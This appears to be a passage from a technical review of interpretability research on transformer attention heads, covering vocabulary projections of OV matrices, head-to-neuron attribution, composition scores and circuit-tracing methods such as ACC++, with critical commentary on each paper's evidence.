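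They also passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP before applying the OV matrix, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping this step gave better results. This step runs a small part of the model, but on single tokens rather than texts.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 percent. To test this threshold, Elhelo and Geva replaced every OV matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the real ones in its layer. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. The threshold therefore separates trained heads from noise, but a head that passes may still fail on most of the relation's pairs.

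The number of heads per relation varies widely. For country to capital, 60 heads pass in GPT-2 XL, 31 in Pythia 12B and 5 in Llama-3.1 8B, while almost no head in any model maps words to their homophones. Scores also range widely, with no clear gap between a few specialized heads and the rest.

Many heads implement several relations, sometimes from different groups. Among the heads that pass the test for at least one relation, 38 percent cover more than one group in GPT-2 XL, 29 percent in Phi-2, 20 percent in each Pythia model and 11 percent in each Llama model. Between 20 and 36 percent of these heads suppress the target of at least one relation.

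In the Llama models, heads that share value weights under grouped-query attention often implement the same relation, or one head promotes the target that another suppresses. This makes sense because these heads extract the same information from a token and differ only in the output weights they apply to it.

### Comparing the scores with running models

A score from the weights is useful only if it matches what the head does on real text. To test this, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the last position, projected it onto the vocabulary, and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens. Repeating this for every pair gave each head a second score, based on its outputs. They measured how the two scores correlated across all the heads in a model.

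One version of the test forced each head to attend only to the word in question. For most relations in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95. When the heads could attend to the whole prompt, the correlation changed little for many relations but fell for some.

| Relation, Llama-3.1 8B | Attending only to the word | Attending freely |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
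| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Workplace of a profession | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The last two relations are hard to judge because no head in this model scores above 0.18 for companies or 0.10 for workplaces. The drop for last letters is more informative, since it suggests that some heads do something else when the rest of the prompt is available. The drops are larger in the Pythia models, even for simple operations. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45.

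The agreement between the two scores supports only the assumption that the embedding of "England" can stand in for the vector at that position many layers later, which is true for most relations. It is not evidence that vocabulary words are the right description of a head's output, because both scores use the unembedding matrix to determine what the head promotes.

Removing heads is a more independent test. Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by their score for a relation, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". They measured how often the model still answered correctly and compared this with removing the same number of random heads.

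| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, year to next year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
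| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The result for capitals in Pythia 12B is striking and specific to that task, since accuracy on two control tasks only went from 0.89 to 0.90. But the experiment removed 75 heads, more than twice the 31 that pass the 15 percent threshold, because any head with a score above zero was eligible. It therefore shows that the ranking finds heads the model needs for capitals, but not that the threshold picks out the right set.

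Removal was less specific for other relations. Removing 150 heads selected for comparatives in Pythia 12B cut accuracy on that task from 0.91 to 0.20, but also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. In the Llama models the effects were often smaller, and Llama-3.1 8B could evidently translate English to Spanish without the heads selected for that task. Those heads may still promote Spanish words when given English ones.

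### Describing a head without a list of relations

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do. For the second direction, starting from a head, Elhelo and Geva first find the tokens that its OV matrix affects most. They measure this by how much the matrix lengthens or shortens a token's embedding:

saliency of token t = length of e_t W_VO / length of e_t

Dividing by the original length removes the advantage of tokens with long embeddings. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the five highest entries in each token's row of M, and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe any pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings found this way have almost no overlap with the largest entries of M.

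Few people would have thought to test for some of the patterns. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, so that "week" promotes "month", "month" promotes "year" and "years" promotes "decade". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Napoleon" to 1800. A head in GPT-2 XL links science fiction terms, with "Jedi" promoting "lightsaber" and "Klingon" promoting "starship".

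GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 percent of the 2,224 heads in these two models. The rate was 60 to 96 percent in the middle and upper layers and 20 to 60 percent in the early and last ones. Five graduate students checked 272 randomly chosen heads. In 80 percent of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern. In 87 percent of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students didn't see. If those rates hold for all the heads, people would see a pattern in a little under half of them. When the students did see a pattern, GPT-4o rarely missed it, and they rated less than 2 percent of its descriptions as poor.

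Singular value decomposition can also summarise a head's weights by splitting the OV matrix into separate channels, each with a direction it reads, a direction it writes and a strength. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) projected these directions onto the vocabulary to study heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B that earlier work had linked to factual answers. Elhelo and Geva object to an earlier use of singular vectors because it ignores which inputs lead to which outputs, and a list of words a head can write is indeed less informative than a list of input-output pairs. The decomposition is more useful where there are no tokens to pair. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applied it to the image-processing half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and described each direction with a few entries from a large pool of concepts.

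### What the table leaves out

MAPS ignores the QK matrix, so its scores don't show when a head will attend to a token. In GPT-2 Small, MAPS recovered the three heads that copy names and the two that suppress them in a known circuit for the John and Mary task. It also found 21 more name-copying heads, six of which the earlier study of that circuit had listed as backups. One of the other 15, head 11 in layer 8, has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names. When Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted the name in only 23 percent of cases. On a prompt that showed names being repeated, it did so in 92 percent. The head can copy names, but the first prompt seldom led it to attend to them.

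The second limitation is that both words in every pair must be single tokens, which left only 32 countries and capitals for the Pythia models. Elhelo and Geva therefore collected new pairs for 11 relations, with source words of several tokens, and repeated the correlation test on GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower, and in the rest it fell by no more than 0.13. So a score based on single-token country names also works for longer ones, presumably because earlier layers gather a name's meaning at its last token. The targets were still single tokens, however, and no list of word pairs can describe idioms or heads that track positions.

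MAPS also leaves out the biases that some models add to the value and output vectors. This appears to be a minor problem, because the outputs in the correlation test included the value bias and the scores still matched them well.

The method finds relations mostly in the middle and upper layers, and the students also found early heads harder to interpret. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads may compute general features for later layers in a form that the output vocabulary can't express. Zhang and colleagues say the primary limitation of all vocabulary projection is its assumption that a middle layer's vectors use the same coordinates as the output.

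### Using heads that read text in images

Even if the residual stream at some layer isn't in the output's coordinates, a head that reads from it may be able to translate it into them. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to vision-language models, which turn each patch of an image into a vector and pass the vectors to a language model alongside the text.

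The researchers began with a narrow task, optical character recognition (OCR). They placed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and projected each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They then ranked heads by the average probability of the correct word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10 percent of heads with their averages, the model could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to random heads from late layers did less damage.

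These heads turned out to do more than read text. When the researchers made them attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". To apply the same translation everywhere at once, they added up the OV matrices of the selected heads:

L = sum of W_V W_O over the top 10 percent of heads

Multiplying a vector by L gives the sum of what all these heads would write if they attended fully to it. The logit lens then turns that sum into words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, built a similar matrix from heads that copy the meanings of words in text. MAPS also uses the OV and unembedding matrices, but its inputs are token embeddings, whereas the input here is a vector from a model processing a real image.

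The result is readable even at layer 0, where the image vectors enter the language model. A patch of sky gives "cloud", while the ordinary logit lens gives mostly noise. In a test on photographs of everyday objects, the highest probability the new lens gave to an object's name separated images with the object from images without it almost perfectly at every layer. The ordinary lens did less well, especially in early and middle layers. Using the weights of all heads instead of the selected ones also made the separation weaker.

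Locating the object within the image was harder. The new lens scored 0.190 in Qwen3-VL-8B, where 1 means the highlighted patches match the object exactly. The ordinary lens scored 0.161 and random heads scored 0.167. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may store general information about an image in arbitrary patches, which would make any map of highlighted patches inaccurate.

Most of the selected heads are in late layers, so in normal operation they never read a layer 0 vector. The words at layer 0 therefore show information that these weights can extract, but the model doesn't necessarily use it at that point. To test whether the model uses it at all, the researchers ran the translation backwards. They used an approximate inverse of L, restricted to its strongest directions, to find the vectors that the heads would translate as "tractor" and "revolver". In every image patch and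 at every layer, they removed the tractor vector and added the revolver vector in proportion, four times as strongly. Qwen3-VL-8B then described a photograph of a tractor as a surreal image of a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. The description still included the wheels, the licence plate and the driver.

Over 256 images, such edits worked better than edits made directly with the unembedding vectors for the same words. This is good evidence that the directions found through the heads' weights matter to the model's description of an image. The edits changed every layer at once, so they do not show which layers use those directions.

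## Reading a head through the neurons it activates

When a head affects the output through later components instead of directly, it helps to identify which components respond to it. Neo and colleagues do this with MLP neurons, describing a head by the later neurons it activates.

They also wanted to explain how heads help predict words that haven't appeared in the text yet, which research on copying heads doesn't explain.

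### Neurons that stand for a word

If a neuron's output weights point towards the embedding of "go", activating the neuron raises the logit of "go". Neo and colleagues call this a next-token neuron, and they find such neurons with a congruence score:

congruence of a neuron = largest value of (output weights · embedding of t) over all tokens t

GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and 720 heads. The best-matching neuron for most tokens is in a late layer, so the researchers took the 40 highest-scoring neurons from each of the last five layers, 200 in all.

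GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the congruence score is a vocabulary projection of a neuron's output weights. The method applies this projection near the end of the network, where few layers remain that could change the neuron's output, but this limits the method to describing a head by the particular words the head helps to predict.

### From a neuron back to its heads

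For each neuron, Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and kept the 20 that activated it most. They removed text from the start of each prompt for as long as the neuron kept at least 80 percent of its activation, and discarded any prompts that were still over 100 tokens long. In one case, a news article about a baseball team was cut to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".

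They then scored every head on every prompt. For a head with output h and a neuron with input weights w, the score is

head attribution score = h · w

This is the 3 in the Paris and Rome example. Heads in later layers than the neuron score zero because they can't affect it. A head counts as active on a prompt if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

This threshold is relative, so a head can pass it without contributing much. If the scores of 720 heads were normally distributed noise, about 16 would pass on each prompt. The rule also excludes heads that reduce the neuron's activation, since their scores are negative.

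For each neuron, Neo and colleagues kept the heads that were active on 25 to 75 percent of its prompts. They gave GPT-4 the active and inactive prompts and asked what made the head active. One head activates a neuron that promotes "as" after "will be available as early" and "would reach as high", but not in "such as" or "so long as". GPT-4's explanation was that the head responds to approximate times, ranges and comparisons of level. Another neuron promotes "number". One head activates it in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and a second head activates it in identification numbers, such as "mobile number" and "passport number".

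Comparing the prompts can distinguish the two "number" heads, which a list of promoted words couldn't do if both simply promoted "number". However, because of how heads are selected, the analysis excludes any head that drives the neuron on all 20 prompts, even though such a head may matter most.

Each explanation also applies to a specific head-neuron pair. Head 519, which activates the "number" neuron in rankings, also appears in the paper's worked example for "as", where GPT-4 labels it as an approximate range.

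### Scoring the explanations

To test an explanation, Neo and colleagues found ten new prompts that strongly activated the neuron. GPT-4 saw only the explanation and a prompt, and had to say whether the head would be active. The researchers compared its answers with the heads' real scores:

explanation score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the correct "active" and "inactive" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. The paper calls this the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but those rates are TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP). The formula as written instead averages how often GPT-4 is right when it answers "active" and how often it is right when it answers "inactive".

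The researchers probably computed the formula as written, and the description is wrong. When GPT-4 never gives one of the two answers, they use only the other half of the formula. Only the formula as written needs this rule, because they had already excluded heads for which all ten prompts were actually active or all were inactive.

The difference affects how we should read the scores. Suppose a head is active on two of the ten prompts and GPT-4 answers "inactive" every time. The average of the true rates would be 0.5, the right score for a useless explanation. The written formula, with the rule for missing answers, gives 8/10, or 0.8. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that an explanation is better than guessing, and scores need to be compared with a baseline.

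Neo and colleagues provide a baseline by repeating the procedure on random neurons from the same five layers of GPT-2 Large. The mean score was 0.575 for next-token neurons and 0.558 for random ones. The two sets of scores differ reliably (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²), with next-token neurons scoring high more often, but the 0.017 gap between the means is tiny. When GPT-4 was given 30 prompts instead of 20, the mean for next-token neurons fell to 0.565, a drop of more than half that gap.

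| Model | Mean explanation score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.650 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.610 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 |
| GPT-2 Large, random neurons | 0.558 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.621 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.574 |

The smaller models have higher means, but the only baseline comes from GPT-2 Large, so we can't tell whether next-token neurons score higher than random neurons in the smaller models. The paper says that the scores in all of these models lean towards the high end, but in its figure for GPT-2 Medium they lean towards the low end.

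Some individual heads do score highly, but with hundreds of heads and ten test prompts per head, a few would do so by chance. The "as" and "number" examples are plausible, though confirming each one would take many more prompts.

GPT-4 also repeatedly missed one pattern. Some heads were active only when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase that the neuron's word had followed. One such prompt contains "How many minutes are there between 4:18 PM" and later "How many minutes are there". GPT-4 wrote instead that the active prompts had a more complex context, or pointed to their length. They were longer because the shortening step had to keep the first occurrence of the phrase. Each prompt repeats a different phrase, so the active prompts have no words in common for GPT-4 to find. A better explainer model might well spot the pattern from the same prompts.

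### Removing the head

The explanation score tests only whether GPT-4 can predict a dot product. To find out whether the heads affect the model's predictions, Neo and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero one at a time and measured the probability of the neuron's word. In all three sizes of GPT-2, the probability fell more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was inactive.

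The differences were statistically clear, but the changes were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that backup heads may take over from the missing one, an effect called self-repair.

Even a large drop wouldn't have shown that the head works through the neuron, because the head might promote "as" directly or through other neurons.

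Path patching could separate these routes, because it changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other effects alone. A first run would keep the head intact but subtract its contribution from the input to this one neuron. The drop in the probability of "as" would measure the head's effect through the neuron. A second run would zero the head but hold the neuron at its original activation, so any drop would come from other routes. If the neuron is the main route, the first drop should be close to the drop from zeroing the whole head, and the second should be small.

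### What the dot product leaves out

A neuron responds to the normalised sum of everything in the stream, plus a bias. Before the activation function, its value is

z = b + Σ_c (c · w′) / s

where b is the neuron's bias, c runs over everything written to the stream so far, s is the normalisation scale, and w′ is the neuron's input weights with the learned gain merged in. One head's share is therefore (h · w′) / s. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, uses this form, with the scale included.

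Leaving out s doesn't change which heads count as active, because s divides every head's score by the same number at a given position in a given prompt. Omitting it does affect comparisons of scores between prompts. Leaving out the gain is more serious, because the gain weights the coordinates unequally and can change the order of the heads.

A score's effect on the neuron depends on the bias and the other inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −2, a head contributes 3 and everything else contributes 1. The activation is 2. Without the head, the sum is −1 and the neuron is off, so the head's 3 raised the activation by only 2. If other inputs kept the neuron off, as in the last version of the Paris and Rome example, the 3 wouldn't change the activation at all. Neo and colleagues avoid that second case by choosing prompts on which the neuron is very active, so their results don't cover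 ordinary text, where the neuron is usually less active.

The score also counts only the head's direct contribution to the neuron. A head in an early layer can influence a neuron in layer 31 through many heads and neurons in between, and the dot product misses this indirect influence.

### Neurons with two input vectors

GPT-2 and Pythia have one vector of input weights per neuron, but most current models use gated neurons, which have two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied them in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In most of these models, the activation is

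activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalised stream. The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

A head now has two attribution scores for each neuron, one for the gate and one for the input. In all 12 models, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular for most neurons, so one score is of little use for predicting the other.

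The two scores are also multiplied together, so a head's share of the activation is no longer well defined. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the gate and 1 to the input, and everything else contributes 2 and 3. If we assume Swish leaves these numbers unchanged, the activation is (2 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 16. Without the head it is 2 × 3 = 6, so removing the head lowers the activation by 10. Removing only its contribution to the gate lowers it by 8, and removing only its contribution to the input lowers it by 4. These add up to 12 rather than 10 because both include the product of the head's two contributions, 2 × 1 = 2.

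Signs are also harder to interpret. If the gate is open and the input is negative, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts its output weights. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" in this way, in contexts that mention time. A head that writes about time has a negative dot product with this neuron's input weights, so the ordinary score would suggest that the head suppresses the neuron, although the head helps to predict "when". The congruence score would miss the neuron's link to "when" because the neuron's output weights point away from that word.

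Two perpendicular vectors can detect the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses them as its gate and input vectors responds positively only if the hidden state matches both. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and suggest that it lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely. A head that writes (1, 0) would open the gate without activating the neuron, so an adapted version of Neo and colleagues' method would need both the gate and input scores.

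### Heads that summarise nearby text

Gibson used head-to-neuron dot products to study six of the twelve heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. This setting is much simpler because the stream contains only token and position embeddings.

The weight that a head gives to position i depends on how far away the position is and which token is there. Gibson separates the two approximately:

A_i = p_i c_i / Σ_j p_j c_j

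Here p, the positional kernel, is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same, and c_i depends on the token at position i. The six heads spread their attention widely, and their kernels are similar. An earlier post on the same heads, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, describes a smooth decay over about 50 tokens. Because the denominator averages over so many tokens, it changes little between ordinary texts, and Gibson treats it as a constant.

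With the denominator fixed, the six heads' combined contribution to a neuron becomes a weighted sum over nearby words:

contribution of the six heads ≈ Σ_i p_i × t(token at i)

The number t(x) is how much the word x raises or lowers the neuron's input. Apart from scaling, it is the sum of e_x W_V W_O · w over the six heads. This is the token-by-token table from the previous section with the neuron's input weights w in place of the unembedding matrix, so this step doesn't assume that the heads write in the output's coordinates.

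Sorting words by t shows what a neuron responds to. For neuron 704, "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "centre" are near the top, and "color", "program" and "Texas" are near the bottom. The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson needed one sample text to set the denominators, but the neuron wasn't active on it, so Gibson discovered this distinction from the weights. The same procedure found hundreds of neurons for other kinds of context, including religious text and code.

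On 1,000 texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the heads' true contributions and left about 14 percent of their variance unexplained. It does worse on unusual text. In the Bible, for example, it underestimates contributions because the unusual frequency of words such as "the" and "of" changes the denominators.

Looking for one meaning per head would be misleading here, because the neuron receives the sum of the six outputs. According to the earlier post, the directions these heads write also need not line up with single neurons, so even a complete list of neurons may describe their output poorly. The method is also hard to extend to newer models, because most of them use rotary position encoding, which can change how a head ranks two words depending on their positions.

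Deeper neurons depend on text that is further away. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, attention heads must have brought in information from more distant tokens. Heads also carry neurons' outputs to later positions. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position, and only a head in a later layer could have moved its contribution forward.

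### Tracing circuits between neurons

If heads mainly carry information from some neurons to others, researchers could treat them as connections in a map of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such maps, or circuits, for Llama-3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One task was to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject.

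They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in activation would change the result. They held the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed while computing the gradient. For gated neurons, they halved the gradient along each of the two inputs. In the example above, halving credits the head with 6 of the neuron's 16 and everything else with 10. These shares add up to 16, but removing the head would lower the neuron's value by 10, not 6, so a head's share does not predict the effect of removing it.

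The researchers therefore tested their circuits on the original model. They kept about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position, and replaced all the others with their average activations. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Replacing those 200 instead removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output vector required about 100 times as many units as those built from neurons, as one would expect if those coordinates have no special meaning.

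The small count of two hundred excludes the heads, all of which kept running. The tracing also holds attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does.

Arora and colleagues estimated connections between neurons in two ways, either including or blocking routes through other neurons. They found better circuits when they blocked those routes and counted only what passes through the residual stream and the attention heads. Keeping 10 percent of the candidate connections preserved over 80 percent of the effect. This somewhat supports counting only direct contributions to a neuron, as Neo and colleagues do, but the evidence comes from connections between neurons on one simple task.

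The method also works on two-step questions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found 257 important neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state.

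*ADAG* automates the selection and labelling of neurons, which doesn't scale when done by hand. It groups neurons that respond to the same input words and have similar effects on the output, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. Another model then predicts the group's behaviour from the description, much as GPT-4 did for heads. For eight groups from the state-capital circuit, automatic descriptions predicted the influence of input words about as well as human ones, with mean correlations of 0.774 and 0.779. The automatic descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.812 against 0.648. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score.

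All of these circuits start from gradients, which only estimate an intervention's effect and can miss important components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train a ranking of components. Each training step draws a random number k, leaves roughly the top k components unchanged, and moves the others towards their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

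One version ranks single neurons and attention heads together, so it can show that a head and a neuron both matter for a task, but not that the head acts through the neuron. The version that ranks connections could test this link, but it treats each MLP layer as a single unit.

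## Studying the raw output in its own terms

Researchers can describe a head's output using the directions for vocabulary tokens or MLP neurons, but the output need not match either set. Heads also write information about position, sentence structure and repetition. Much of this information corresponds to no single word and affects the prediction only through other heads.

For example, a model can copy a repeated phrase using two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An early head attends from each token to the one before it, so its output at "Potter" encodes that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", a later head, called an induction head, uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raises the logit of "Potter". The induction head's output is easy to read as the word "Potter". The early head's output might project to "Harry",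 but the projection would omit the essential information that "Harry" came one position earlier.

Some researchers describe outputs like this one using directions from the weights of the heads that receive those outputs. Others train a dictionary of directions on many activations.

### Composition scores

A head's output can change a later head's queries, keys or values. The 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues gives each of these routes a composition score, which measures how well the directions one head writes match the directions another head reads. Let OV₁ be the OV matrix of the earlier head, and QK₂ and OV₂ the matrices of the later one:

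query score = ‖OV₁ QK₂‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖)

key score = ‖OV₁ QK₂ᵀ‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖)

value score = ‖OV₁ OV₂‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖OV₂‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 0 if the later head reads from none of the directions that the earlier head can write to. It is 1 only if each matrix uses a single direction and the two directions coincide.

The same formula works for a head and a neuron. If the head in the Paris and Rome example could write only multiples of (2, 1, 0), its score with the neuron's input weights (0, 3, −1) would be the head attribution score of 3 divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is 3 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.42.

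Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the score for every possible pair of heads, neurons and embedding matrices in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If the directions of one component were random, the squared score would average exactly 1/d, which gives a chance score of about 0.036 for GPT-2 Small. In the trained model, 55 percent of the key scores were at least two standard deviations above chance and 34 percent were at least two below. Most value scores were below chance. Almost all scores in untrained models were close to chance, so training produces both the high and the low scores.

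The scores also recovered the connections behind copying, without any text being run through the model. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which attends to the previous token, has the highest key score with each of the model's five induction heads.

Wang then grouped the heads by their strongest connections. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 percent of this improvement, while doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed 1.9 percent. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent. Wang had therefore used the weights to find other heads that copying depends on. Wang chose this group because its function was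 already known, so the experiment doesn't show that the other four groups have functions of their own.

In a further experiment, Wang pooled the weights of all heads to find the directions that most of them share, and selected two that carry much more information about position than about tokens. Deleting those two directions from the residual stream removed 82 to 96 percent of the improvement on repeated text in six models. But it also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. An increase of eight nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 3,000. A model damaged that badly could hardly copy anything, so only the GPT-2 results are reasonable evidence about copying in particular.

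A high composition score means that two heads can be connected, but they may never exchange anything on a given text. A low score doesn't rule out an important connection, because the squared score is an average over all pairs of directions that the two heads use, weighted by how strongly they use them, and one important direction could be lost in that average.

### Channels inside a QK matrix

Singular value decomposition separates the directions instead of averaging them. Applied to a QK matrix, it rewrites the attention score, before scaling, as a sum:

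score_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(x_j · v_k)

Each term is a possible channel. The head compares the attending position with the direction u_k and the attended position with v_k, then multiplies the two results by a strength σ_k. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 channels. In the "Harry Potter" example, u_k might detect that the token at the attending position is "Harry", and v_k might detect that the token just before the attended position is "Harry".

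Wang reports that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) showed that particular pairs of distant heads communicate through only a few such directions. They chose one or two channels by hand in each case and relied mostly on composition scores. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) objected that the channels that matter depend on the text, so one can't identify them from the weights alone.

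Their alternative is to run the model once and examine the terms of the sum for one pair of positions. Typically a few terms are large and positive, while many small ones cancel out. The researchers discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms were 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, they would keep 6 and 4, because the other four add up to −0.5. The two remaining terms give a score of 10, close to the true score of 9.5. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, this rule usually left 20 channels or fewer, and often only two or three.

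The next step is to find which earlier heads wrote along the remaining directions. As with head attribution scores, this means taking the dot product of each earlier head's output with another vector, but that vector now comes from a later head instead of a neuron. This doesn't require deciding in advance what the output means. The part of the output along u_k or v_k matters because it helps determine where a later head attends.

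### Tracing one attention decision with ACC++

In 2025 Franco and Crovella developed this into a method called attention-causal communication, or ACC. It looks for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop a head from attending to a particular position. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, revised the method as ACC++, which works as follows:

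1. Choose a head and two positions, one attending to the other.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Take the part of each output that lies along each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight. Remove the candidates from the top of the list, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

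The method then does the same for the attended position with the directions v_k. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has roughly 9,000 candidates on each side. To build a whole circuit, the researchers start with the heads that directly affect the answer's logit, trace the signals behind their attention, and repeat this for every head they reach.

ACC++ improves on ACC mainly in the fourth step, where it recomputes the actual attention weight after each removal. ACC estimated effects on the raw attention scores, so it could include signals that raise every position's score equally and therefore leave the attention weights unchanged after softmax. ACC also chose components and directions separately, which let in combinations that had no effect.

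These changes shrink the circuits considerably. For the John and Mary task, the average circuit fell from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154 in GPT-2 Small, and from 688 and 7,086 to 87 and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals lie along a single direction. The smaller circuits still pass the test in step 4, which concerns attention weights, not the final answer. In separate tests on the John and Mary task, removing some of the signals often changed the model's performance measurably, although it barely changed the residual stream.

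To describe a signal, Franco and colleagues searched ordinary text for the pairs of positions where it was strongest and asked a language model what those pairs had in common. They then checked whether a language model accepted the description more often for the strongest pairs than for random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient because a vaguely right description can pass.

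### Different signals for the same task

ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, so it can show whether a model always solves a task in the same way. Franco and colleagues varied which name comes first in the John and Mary prompts, and used 15 templates to vary the surrounding wording. They treated each circuit as a set of connections and directions, and grouped circuits that shared many of these.

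In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups based on the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on the wording. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden both patterns.

The two groups in GPT-2 Small use many of the same heads, including head 9 in layer 9, which strongly promotes the right name. But this head receives very different signals in the two groups. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, the signals have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

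A list of promoted words would probably not have suggested "second item in a parallel pair", but this description is still a language model's guess from examples. The difference between the two groups of circuits is firmer evidence because it comes from the directions themselves rather than descriptions of them.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. Circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model reused components across languages, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. Circuits for more closely related languages had more in common, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

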